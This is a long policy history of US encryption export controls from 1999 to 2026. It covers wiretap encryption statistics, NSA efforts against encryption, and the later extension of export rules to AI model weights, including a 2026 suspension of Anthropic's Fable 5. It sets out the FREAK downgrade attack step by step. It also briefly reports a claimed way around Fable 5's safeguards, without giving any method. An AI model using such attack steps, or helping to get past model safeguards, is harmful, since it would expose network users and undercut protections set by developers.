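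To qualify as retail, a product had to be generally available to the public, for example through shops, mail order or free downloads. Its encryption had to be difficult for users to change, and the supplier could not have customized it for a particular buyer. Users also had to be able to install the product without much help from the supplier. BXA's examples of qualifying products included general-purpose operating systems, small office routers and programs that used Netscape's system for secure web connections. High-end network equipment did not qualify.

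The rules restricted published source code the least. BXA said that this was partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development. Exporters had to notify BXA by the time of export, which BXA estimated would take five minutes, but they did not have to wait for an answer. Americans could also help foreigners work with the code. If the author charged a royalty on products that others built with the code, a different license exception applied, on similar terms.

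### Three exports under the rule

Suppose a student in Ohio had written a cipher, or encryption algorithm, with 256-bit keys and wanted to put the source code on a free website in February 2000. The student could email BXA the web address and publish the code at the same moment. The website did not have to check where visitors came from. Knowingly sending the code to Iran, for example by emailing it to someone in Tehran, was illegal. But under the rule, posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowledge of a forbidden export, so the student would not have broken the law if the same person downloaded it from the website.

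The student would have had more trouble with a compiled version. BXA treated free downloads of compiled programs as retail products, so it had to review the object code before the student could rely on the retail category. Anyone with a compiler could produce the same program from the source code in minutes, and BXA ended this difference in treatment in October.

The second exporter is a company with a 128-bit web browser. If BXA had already reviewed a version with shorter keys, a company officer could send a letter certifying that the encryption had changed only in key length. The company could then ship the 128-bit version to non-government users. It needed a new classification to treat the browser as retail and supply governments too. Until then, its website had to screen out foreign government addresses and have users confirm that the software was not for a government.

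A free browser for the general public was a nearly ideal example of a retail product. Once BXA agreed that it was one, the company could drop the screening and did not have to report free downloads. It also no longer needed to write software that turned on strong encryption only when a user visited an approved bank.

A company that built an encrypted network system to a foreign ministry's specifications would have needed a license, because the customized encryption disqualified the system as a retail product and the ministry was a government customer. BXA would have consulted other agencies about whether the sale was consistent with national security and foreign policy. Under the rule, BXA might look favorably on civil uses such as taxes, pensions and courts. The rule's examples did not include diplomatic messages, which were presumably among those the NSA most wanted to read.

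The company could sell the same system to a commercial bank in the same country after one review. It would then list the bank's name and address and the quantity sold in its next half-yearly report. The bank could not pass the system to the ministry without permission. The ministry's staff could freely download the 128-bit browser, which would protect their connections to secure websites but not give the ministry a secure network of its own.

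### Matching Europe

In October 2000, the licensing rules began to depend on where the foreign ministry was. The European Union had eased encryption exports among 23 countries, and on July 17 the White House announced that it would respond. On October 19 the Bureau of Export Administration removed the distinction between government and private customers in the EU and in Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. An American company could now sell its custom network to a ministry in Berlin as soon as it had filed a complete request for classification. The main exception was for tools designed to break encryption. The company still needed a license to sell to ministries outside these countries.

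The October rule also extended the lighter treatment to object code, such as the student's compiled program, if the source code qualified and people could get the object code free of charge. BXA dropped the review for goods such as cameras and refrigerators that were controlled only because they used short-range wireless encryption like Bluetooth.

Companies that commented on the January rule had called it too complicated and asked for fewer reports. BXA said it had greatly reduced the reporting, although its estimate of the time each half-yearly report would take rose from four hours to eight. Kelly Blough of the security company NAI told HPCwire (2000) that the requirements were "still pretty onerous" and that many other countries did not impose them. This complaint was about paperwork, whereas five years earlier companies had complained that they could not sell the product at all.

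### Published code from 2000 to 2026

Later administrations continued to loosen the rules on published encryption code, mostly with little public attention.

| Date | Treatment of published encryption code |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | Source code needs notice to BXA but no review. It remains under the EAR. |
| October 2000 | Free object code made from that source code gets the same treatment. |
| January 2011 | Published mass-market object code leaves the EAR once the maker has met the classification requirements. |
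| September 2016 | Source code leaves the EAR once the publisher has sent notice. Object code made from it follows if it is also published. |
| March 2021 | Most source code no longer needs notice. |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) changed the rules mainly for programs whose makers keep the source code secret, such as free phone apps.

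The 2016 rule (Federal Register, 2016) changed the legal position of source code more than it changed what publishers had to do. Code exported under a license exception remains under the EAR, and the exporter must keep meeting the exception's conditions. Code outside the EAR has no such conditions, but a programmer still had to send the same email to qualify for that status.

The 2021 rule, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), ended the email requirement for most published source code. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called this a "subtle but important win for free speech". The rule still requires notice for "non-standard cryptography". According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has approved. A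 cryptographer who has already published a paper describing a new algorithm can therefore probably post the code without sending notice.

Under § 742.15 of the EAR, as it stood in April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not control published encryption source code, even if the author charges a royalty on products made with it. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher must first email the web address or a copy of the code to the bureau and a second official. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* reduces these rules to two questions for programmers: whether the code is publicly available, and whether it uses standard cryptography or, if not, the publisher has sent the required email.

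The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still describes the email as a general condition for published source code, as it was before 2021. This can mislead readers, because the regulation is the binding text. The guidance is more useful in explaining that a product does not count as published merely because it contains open-source encryption. A company that builds a private messaging program around a free encryption library has made a new item and must work out how the rules apply to the whole program.

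After these changes, the rule that treats posting encryption online as an export covers fewer cases. It can still apply to a free app if the maker has kept the source code secret and has not yet classified the app.

### What still needs permission

Commercial products also became easier to export. In June 2002, a new rule let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits without a license after a 30-day review (Federal Register 2002). In 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security ended the 30-day wait for most of these products. Companies could instead register once, classify their less sensitive products themselves, and submit a list each year. The 2016 rule abolished the registration requirement.

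But since 1996 the regulation has required a license to export controlled encryption to any country except Canada, unless an exception applies. The exceptions have become so broad that most exporters never apply for a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the main exception and shows which products still concern the government. Companies must submit some products for classification, including high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, encryption customized for governments, emergency-service radios and tools for breaking into networks. The threshold for network equipment is 250 megabits of encrypted traffic per second on a private network. Companies can generally ship these products to a group of favored countries as soon as they file the classification request. Elsewhere they usually have to wait 30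 days, and many sales to governments need a license.

The company with the custom network would therefore face much the same rules in 2026 as in October 2000. It could supply a ministry in Berlin after filing its request, but would need a license to supply one outside the favored countries. The browser company could normally classify its own product and start shipping. The student could usually publish the cipher without contacting the government.

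The current exception bars exports to countries on two lists, one of state supporters of terrorism and one of countries under American embargo, rather than to seven named states. The NSA can no longer stop most exports, but its officials still review the classification requests and reports, so it learns about the more sensitive ones.

### Why the government gave way

The order of events rules out some explanations and makes others more likely.

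| Date | Event | Type of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| December 3, 1998 | Wassenaar members agree on new encryption limits | Allies |
| January 19, 1999 | France announces that it will free encryption | Allies |
| February 25, 1999 | Goodlatte introduces the SAFE Act with 204 cosponsors | Congress |
| May 6, 1999 | The Ninth Circuit rules for Bernstein | Courts |
| June 2, 1999 | Germany promises not to restrict encryption | Allies |
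| June 10, 1999 | Hoffman's team publishes its count of 805 foreign products | Commerce |
| June 21, 1999 | The government asks the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case | Courts |
| July 23, 1999 | The last two House committees report on the SAFE Act | Congress |
| September 16, 1999 | The White House announces the new policy | |
| September 30, 1999 | The Ninth Circuit withdraws its May ruling | Courts |
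| January 14, 2000 | BXA issues the first new rule | |
| April 4, 2000 | The Sixth Circuit rules for Junger | Courts |
| July 17, 2000 | The White House responds to looser EU rules | Allies |
| October 19, 2000 | BXA issues the second rule | |

The White House made its announcement 19 weeks after Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling. The ruling could have influenced the announcement, since the government did not yet know whether the case would be heard again. Junger's victory came almost three months after the January rule, too late to have influenced either the announcement or the rule.

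Commercial and congressional pressure best explains the relief for products. Steinberg said the administration had worked with the Computer Systems Policy Project and Americans for Computer Privacy, the two industry groups that had campaigned hardest. The retail category also fits what the software companies wanted to sell. Hamre said the Defense Department would ask the president to veto the SAFE Act if it passed, which suggests that officials thought it still could.

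Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relied mainly on this argument, pointing to foreign sellers and to how quickly software crosses the internet. The allies' influence is clearest in October 2000, when BXA said it was matching the European Union. It is harder to see in September 1999, because the Wassenaar agreement, which Reinsch said the plan was consistent with, let members keep controlling the strongest products.

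The Bernstein ruling is a poor explanation for the relaxed controls on encryption products. The government could have tried to fix the procedural defects the judges found and kept refusing licenses for 128-bit browsers. It had also begun to loosen controls on products for banks and other favored customers before the appeals court ruled.

Hamre gave another explanation, saying that the Defense Department had written the first draft of the strategy itself because it was the largest organization in cyberspace and needed strong encryption as much as anyone. He had an obvious interest in denying that the White House had sacrificed national security to please industry, as a news report had just claimed. But his account is partly plausible, since the armed forces did depend on commercial computers and networks, and the final policy kept the reviews, reports and government licenses that his department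 wanted. His account explains the terms of the relaxation better than its timing, because the department had needed secure computers for years, while the last House committees had reported on the SAFE Act only eight weeks before the announcement.

Nobody at the September briefing mentioned the source code that Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, and the companies selling browsers did not need relief for it. The January rules nevertheless let people publish such code by notifying the government by email instead of getting its permission. Officials could not delay publication after receiving the email, so the rules removed the most serious defect that the Ninth Circuit had found. A government lawyer trying to avoid a second defeat, this time before eleven judges, might well have recommended such a change.

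BXA did not mention the case, however. It cited open-source software, which was becoming commercially important and which Diffie and Landau had identified as especially hard to control. BXA also gave similar relief to authors who charged royalties, which was more than an academic like Bernstein needed. The litigation is still the most likely reason the government stopped requiring permission, and the growth of open source helps explain why the relief was so broad. The public evidence is circumstantial, though internal documents might settle the question.

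People who took part in the dispute or studied it later have emphasized different causes. Diffie and Landau, writing soon after the January rule, described it as the product of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. Peter Swire, the White House's chief counselor for privacy, told reporters in September that open networks such as the internet needed encryption to keep out hackers. On that view, the government had come to see that encryption could protect security as well as threaten it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the dispute from the think tank New America, gave more credit to a broad alliance of companies, technologists and civil-liberties groups.

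These accounts are compatible because the alliance wanted several things and won concessions for different reasons. Industry had the votes in Congress and got most of what it wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the new policy appeared to have satisfied industry. The academics had few votes but a strong court case, and they got the right to publish without asking permission first.

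The government never accepted their legal argument. The regulation in force in 2026 still controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", the reason BXA gave in 1996.

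## What happened after encryption was released

In 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress that widespread use of uncrackable encryption would "devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism" (quoted in Wired, reproduced by the blog Global Political Awakening, 2013). Barbara McNamara of the NSA worried more that encryption would become too common for her agency to read foreign messages quickly. Freeh's prediction is easier to check because Congress later ordered a count.

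### Wiretaps that met encryption

The SAFE Act would have required a count of investigations hindered by encryption, but the bill never became law. *106th Congress Public Law 197* required a narrower count, starting with the year 2000. Prosecutors must report whether investigators encountered encryption in each court-ordered wiretap, and whether it kept them from reading what they intercepted.

For more than a decade, encryption blocked no reported wiretaps. In 2000, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, investigators encountered encryption in 22 of 1,190 wiretaps, and it blocked none of them. In 2006 nobody reported encountering any. In a 2007 mailing-list post, *wiretaps and encryption*, the Columbia University computer scientist Bellovin contrasted that zero with the warnings of the 1990s. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012* recorded the first four wiretaps blocked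 by encryption, among 22 that had encountered it that year or earlier. In 2014 encryption blocked investigators in four of 25 cases, and EPIC's *Slight Decrease in Wiretaps in 2014, Encryption Not a Barrier to Investigations* (2015) concluded that police were not losing access.

That was a fair reading of the 2014 figures, but it was soon out of date. In 2016, investigators encountered encryption in 125 wiretaps, nearly ten times as many as the year before, and could not read the messages in 101 of them, according to Code and Dagger's *5 Things You (Probably) Didn't Know About Wiretaps*. The table combines federal and state wiretaps. Its 2015 figures come from the official report, as quoted in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and the rest come from the courts.

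| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Investigators could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 (2%) | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 (0.3%) | 11 |
| 2018 | 2,937 | 220 (7%) | 192 |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 (14%) | 438 |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 (17%) | 383 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 (26%) | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 (30%) | 486 |

Messaging apps are the most likely explanation for the jump. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users. With this kind of encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so a phone company or app maker that receives a court order can't hand over readable messages. But the official reports don't list which apps investigators encountered.

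The count is incomplete. Prosecutors had submitted no reports on 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps in U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. About 37% of the wiretaps they did report on encountered encryption. The count also excludes reports that fail the courts' quality checks and, by law, intercepts for foreign intelligence, which cover many terrorism and espionage cases. Police may not seek a wiretap if they expect a suspect to use an encrypted app, and the count misses those cases. This might partly explain why the number of authorized wiretaps fell 58% between 2015 and 2025, but the courts attribute much of the latest drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration having cleared a backlog the year before.

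The count also covers wiretap orders rather than lost cases, so an order under which detectives heard every phone call but could not read one app may look the same as an order that produced nothing. Police arrested 5,633 people as a result of wiretaps in 2025, compared with 3,743 in 2012, even though judges authorized almost twice as many wiretaps in 2012. That is hard to reconcile with "devastate", although arrest figures don't include suspects whom police never identified.

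### Going dark

The FBI uses the term "going dark" for cases where it has a court order for evidence but can't read the messages it intercepts or the phones it seizes. In 2014 Apple changed its iPhone software so that the company itself could no longer unlock a customer's phone. Two years later, the Justice Department went to court to make Apple help it unlock the phone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It withdrew the case after an outside party found another way to unlock it.

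The FBI weakened its own argument with poor statistics. *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (The Intercept, 2015) quotes Amy Hess, who ran the bureau's science and technology branch, admitting that the FBI had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data". In May 2018 the FBI acknowledged that it had seriously overstated how many locked devices it held, and promised a corrected number. *FBI Back To Complaining About Encryption* (Cushing, 2024) reports that the bureau had still not supplied one more than six years later. But bad numbers about phones don't make the wiretap figures wrong, and since 2016 those figures have supported the FBI's claim that encryption often defeats a valid court order.

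Police and their critics disagree about how much this matters. Investigators in the 1990s could not get a suspect's location history from a phone or find copies of a suspect's photographs online. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer who helped design the web's encryption system, described 2013 as a golden age of spying. Location records and photographs help a detective place someone at a crime scene, but not find out what two suspects wrote to each other.

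Police want companies to keep some means of producing readable data when a court orders it. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* discusses this proposal as "lawful access", and it resembles the key recovery of the 1990s. Opponents reply that criminals and foreign spies would look for the same means. The dispute remained unresolved on both sides of the Atlantic in 2026.

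The immediate question in Washington is whether the annual defense bill will include the STOP CSAM Act, a bill about child sexual abuse material. Senator Josh Hawley announced in July that he had added it to the Senate's version. Writing for EFF on December 4, Mullin (2026) warned in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that the final version might include the act, and that the act would endanger encrypted messaging.

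Britain went further in early 2025, when its government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers had stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple responded by no longer offering British customers the option to protect their iCloud backups with end-to-end encryption. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government lost a fight over that order and then issued a narrower one covering only British users, which Apple is challenging. Liberty, a civil-liberties group that has brought its own case, expects a final hearing in 2027, according to its campaign page *Tell your MP*.

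### How the NSA adapted

The NSA had lost the public argument, so it looked for other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents that revealed its methods. *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, reports that the agency began spending billions of dollars on this effort in 2000, the year the new export rules came out.

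The NSA often avoided breaking strong encryption directly. It hacked into computers to copy messages before they were encrypted, and it obtained keys from companies through cooperation, court orders or theft. It also spent more than $250 million a year on a program to influence the design of commercial products so that it could exploit them.

The NSA also influenced technical standards. Encryption programs need random numbers to create keys, and someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, approved a random-number generator that the NSA had written. Two Microsoft cryptographers found a serious weakness in it the following year. Ball and colleagues later reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had put the weakness there. NIST (2014) dropped the generator from its recommendations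 and advised users to replace it as soon as possible. By then, companies had built it into products that Americans used too.

The documents support part of McNamara's warning. A 2010 memo described vast amounts of encrypted internet data that the agencies had been discarding and could now exploit. So encryption had deprived them of intelligence for some years, and they later recovered some of it. The memo summarized a briefing on the NSA's accomplishments, so it was unlikely to cover its failures, but other documents show that the agency still couldn't break some encryption. In response to the disclosures, the director of national intelligence said that the agencies would not be doing their job if they didn't try to counter their adversaries' encryption, and that the articles had given those adversaries a road map.

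The NSA also has to protect American communications, so it sometimes supports stronger encryption. On December 2, 2026, it announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that technology companies supported the government's call to replace weak systems.

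### What users gained

By 2015 encryption was a normal part of the web. That March, researchers found that 539,000 of the million most popular domains offered encrypted connections (HTTPS, which browsers have traditionally marked with a padlock). Shoppers' card numbers, patients' records and office email travel over such connections. Current phones encrypt what they store, and popular messaging apps encrypt conversations from end to end, usually without the user having to do anything. A thief who steals a locked phone will usually have trouble reading what is on it.

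The export rules of 2000 only partly explain the growth of online shopping and the spread of strong encryption. Online shopping was already growing under the old controls, which by 1998 included exceptions for banks and online merchants. Foreign programmers were also giving strong encryption away, so it would still have spread if the United States had kept its controls. Foreign companies would then probably have supplied more of it.

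The export rules most clearly affected people abroad who used whatever encryption came with their American software. Such software went on to run most of the world's computers and phones. If the rules had not been relaxed, many of these people would probably have had weak encryption for a few more years, until they switched to other products or the controls became impossible to defend.

The effect of decontrol is harder to judge for phones and messaging. Apple and WhatsApp are American, and the 1996 rules would have prevented them from offering their present encryption worldwide. But they made it the default only 14 to 16 years after the government allowed it. By then people kept private information on devices that were easy to lose, and Snowden's disclosures had given companies a commercial reason to show customers that they could resist the government. Decontrol made these products legal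 to export, but it doesn't explain why companies built them when they did. Nor does it explain the timing of the blocked wiretaps, most of which came after companies made encryption the default.

### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

In 2015 researchers discovered that the old export controls could still harm people who had never used a weakened product. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website's server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s the designers of this system included deliberately weak "export" methods to comply with American rules. Many servers kept accepting these methods long after 2000, mainly to support old browsers.

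Some of these methods used RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. The export version limited that number to 512 bits. (Attackers have much faster methods against such numbers than trying every possibility, so 512 bits here is far weaker than 128 bits in an ordinary encryption key.) The FREAK attack, which researchers announced on March 3, 2015, worked as follows:

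1. The browser asks for normal RSA. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server sends a 512-bit key. It signs the key, so the browser can tell that the key is genuine.
3. The browser should reject the key, because it never asked for a weak one, but a bug makes it accept.
4. The attacker factors the number, recovers the secret that the browser sends, and can then read or alter the connection.

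*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that factoring a weak key cost about $100. Many servers reused the same weak key, so an attacker could factor it in advance.

The Logjam attack, published in May 2015, did much the same to Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret key. This time the mistake was in the system's design. The server's signature did not cover the choice of method, so a browser could not tell a weak exchange from a normal one that happened to use a small number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 82% of the vulnerable popular sites shared a single 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparatory computing on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

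The table shows the share of HTTPS servers that accepted the weak methods. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) and the Logjam figures from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015).

| Servers | FREAK, March 3 | FREAK, March 10 | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
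| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | not given |

The 36.7% fell so quickly because most of those servers seem to have belonged to a few companies, such as Akamai, that deliver web pages for others and could fix thousands of machines at once. In Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green noted that the vulnerable sites included the White House site, the NSA site and the FBI's page for submitting tips.

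These figures measure exposure, not theft. An attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim with a faulty browser. In the days after the announcement, about 18% of page loads on the researchers' test site came from vulnerable browsers, though visitors to such a site are not typical web users.

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls before engineers designed the system. The controls do explain the weak encryption methods, but programmers introduced the browser bug, and website owners had 15 years to switch the old methods off. A third attack, DROWN, exploited another remnant of the controls in 2016, when a third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable to it. Opponents of lawful access often cite these attacks. Adrian is more careful, noting that weakened encryption is different from a backdoor, although both make a fragile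 system more complicated.

Logjam may also explain some of the NSA's success. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could do the preparatory work needed to break a 1024-bit prime. Doing this for one widely used prime would have let it read connections to about two thirds of the virtual private networks of a common type, which companies use to link their offices. The leaked documents are consistent with such an attack but don't prove it.

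### Costs, gains and missing evidence

On the public evidence, decontrol did more good than harm. The disaster the FBI predicted did not occur in the first 15 years. Police now face serious obstacles, but they still make thousands of arrests from wiretaps each year. Hundreds of millions of people abroad got better protection sooner, and companies no longer had to build weak versions whose remnants could endanger everyone.

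That judgment could be wrong, because the most important harm is secret. Intelligence agencies don't publish which messages they failed to read, and they may not know which of those mattered. A single missed warning could outweigh a great deal of convenience. The benefits are also hard to measure, since nobody records the frauds that encryption prevented.

Researchers also cannot compare the United States with a similar country that kept its controls, because France freed encryption at about the same time, Germany had promised not to restrict it, and people everywhere could download the same programs. Britain's dispute with Apple might eventually provide a small comparison, but it concerns one optional feature that customers lost only in 2025.

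## How US export rules have treated AI models

In January 2025, 25 years after the encryption rules of January 2000, the Commerce Department extended the same regulations to AI models. It treated published model weights much more leniently than it had treated published encryption code in 1996, because the new control covered only models whose developers had not published the weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

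In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mostly with the chips that companies use to train AI, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the export control list. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations per second, would need almost four months to reach the threshold.

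BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish the basic design, and a competent rival can work out much of the rest. But producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips, and anyone who steals the weights can copy them and send them anywhere. BIS wrote that a terrorist group with one copy might have the model's full abilities permanently.

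Sending controlled weights to any other country required a license, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was among 18 close partners, such as Britain, Germany and Japan. Companies based in the United States or one of those partners could receive and store the weights in most of the world without a license if they met security conditions. The rule also covered closed weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology, so a developer could not avoid it by training abroad.

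BIS left out four things:

- Published weights needed no license, however much computation had gone into them.
- Closed models no more capable than the best published model were exempt too.
- Foreigners could keep using controlled models over the internet, since the rule put no new limits on access through a website or an API.
- American developers did not need licenses for their foreign employees.

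Under the first exemption, an American developer could have put a controlled weight file on a public website for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. Sending the same file privately to a company in Poland would have required a license, which BIS would probably have refused. BIS presumably expected few companies to give away their most valuable product.

BIS called the exemption consistent with its general practice of not controlling published material. In 1996 it had refused to follow that practice for encryption software. For weights, it also judged that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". Small research groups could test open models for dangers, and small companies could adapt them, as several makers of translation software had. BIS also said that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that it knew of no open model trained with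 more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The exemption therefore depended partly on open models remaining weaker than closed ones, and BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks. It did not suggest that the law required it to exempt published weights.

No developer had to apply for a license under the rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reports that companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and that on May 13 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, a 2026 briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, refers instead to a policy of non-enforcement, which would stop short of a formal repeal.

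### Operations and key lengths

Like the old 40-bit limit on encryption keys, the threshold is a round number that officials used to separate the exports they would allow from those they wanted to stop, and both limits go out of date.

Faster computers only made the 40-bit encryption limit harsher, but technical progress can make the AI threshold either stricter or looser. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so over time the rule would have covered more and more ordinary models. Better training methods loosen the threshold, because developers need less computation to get the same ability. If the computation needed halves every year, a developer can match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model two years later with a quarter of the operations, and the new model falls outside the control.

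Key length also measured what officials cared about more exactly than the number of training operations does. That number is only an indirect measure of how capable a model will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it "a reasonable proxy" and said it might replace it with another measure. BIS acknowledged that developers of closed models were already using secret methods to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

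The Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models no better than the best open one dealt with part of the problem. Unlike the 40-bit limit on encryption, the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved. Had the rule still been in force in July 2026, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 could have freed all but the newest American models from control. BIS had in effect required itself to take availability elsewhere into account, whereas Clinton had let officials decide whether to do so for encryption. But the exemption could only loosen the control, so it did nothing about a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

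### The letter to Anthropic

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to cooperate with the government on new models before releasing them. About ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory control on one company.

The dispute began when another company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), that company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found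 only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. His stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

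Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A restriction on foreigners had also affected Americans in the 1990s, when many used the weaker version of Netscape's browser made for export.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let selected American organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls altogether, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

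In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

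The June action was a letter from a cabinet secretary to one company, although EFF described it as an executive order. Export lawyers call it an "is informed" letter, because BIS informs a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish such letters or ask for comments first, and it had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The full text became public only when Bloomberg published a copy on June 16. Bernstein and Karn also received decisions by letter, but those decisions were based on public regulations that applied to everyone.

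| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published rule, open for comment | Confidential letter to one company |
| What it controlled | Closed weights trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Foreigners using a model online | No new limits | License required |
| Foreign staff of American developers | No license required | License required at first |
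| Published weights | Exempt | Not covered |
| How it ended | Commerce announced its rescission two days before companies had to comply | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the weights stay on the computers Anthropic uses. Lawyers disagreed about whether such an exchange exported anything.

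Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible and separated three things that Commerce might be controlling. The first was the weights, the easiest case because they are the technology itself. A control on them would have affected foreign engineers at Anthropic, possibly including some needed to fix the safeguards, but not ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. The second was the model's answers. The EAR cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that explained how to build such a tool might itself be controlled. The third was any use of the model, though Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that this was an export.

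The letter seems to have relied on the third theory, since it named the two models and did not mention particular answers. To justify such a broad ban on the grounds that some answers were dangerous, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that ordinary use of a model is not an export. Its argument about foreigners in the United States runs as follows:

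1. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code.
2. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because the person has not actually learned anything about it.
3. A Fable user sees an answer, but never the weights, the model's design or its source code.
4. Using Fable therefore releases nothing, and Commerce had no power to forbid it.

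For users abroad, Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions, which companies had relied on for years, were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its supporters evidently thought BIS lacked that power, but this is weaker evidence than the opinions because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt.

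Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can partly recover source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy the model's abilities from them.

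That analogy works, but it understates the government's concern, since distillation had become a large-scale commercial practice. A better answer is that distillation requires a great many questions. That might justify controls on customers who send questions in bulk, or on companies known to train competing models, but it does not explain why a Canadian paralegal needed a license to ask a single question.

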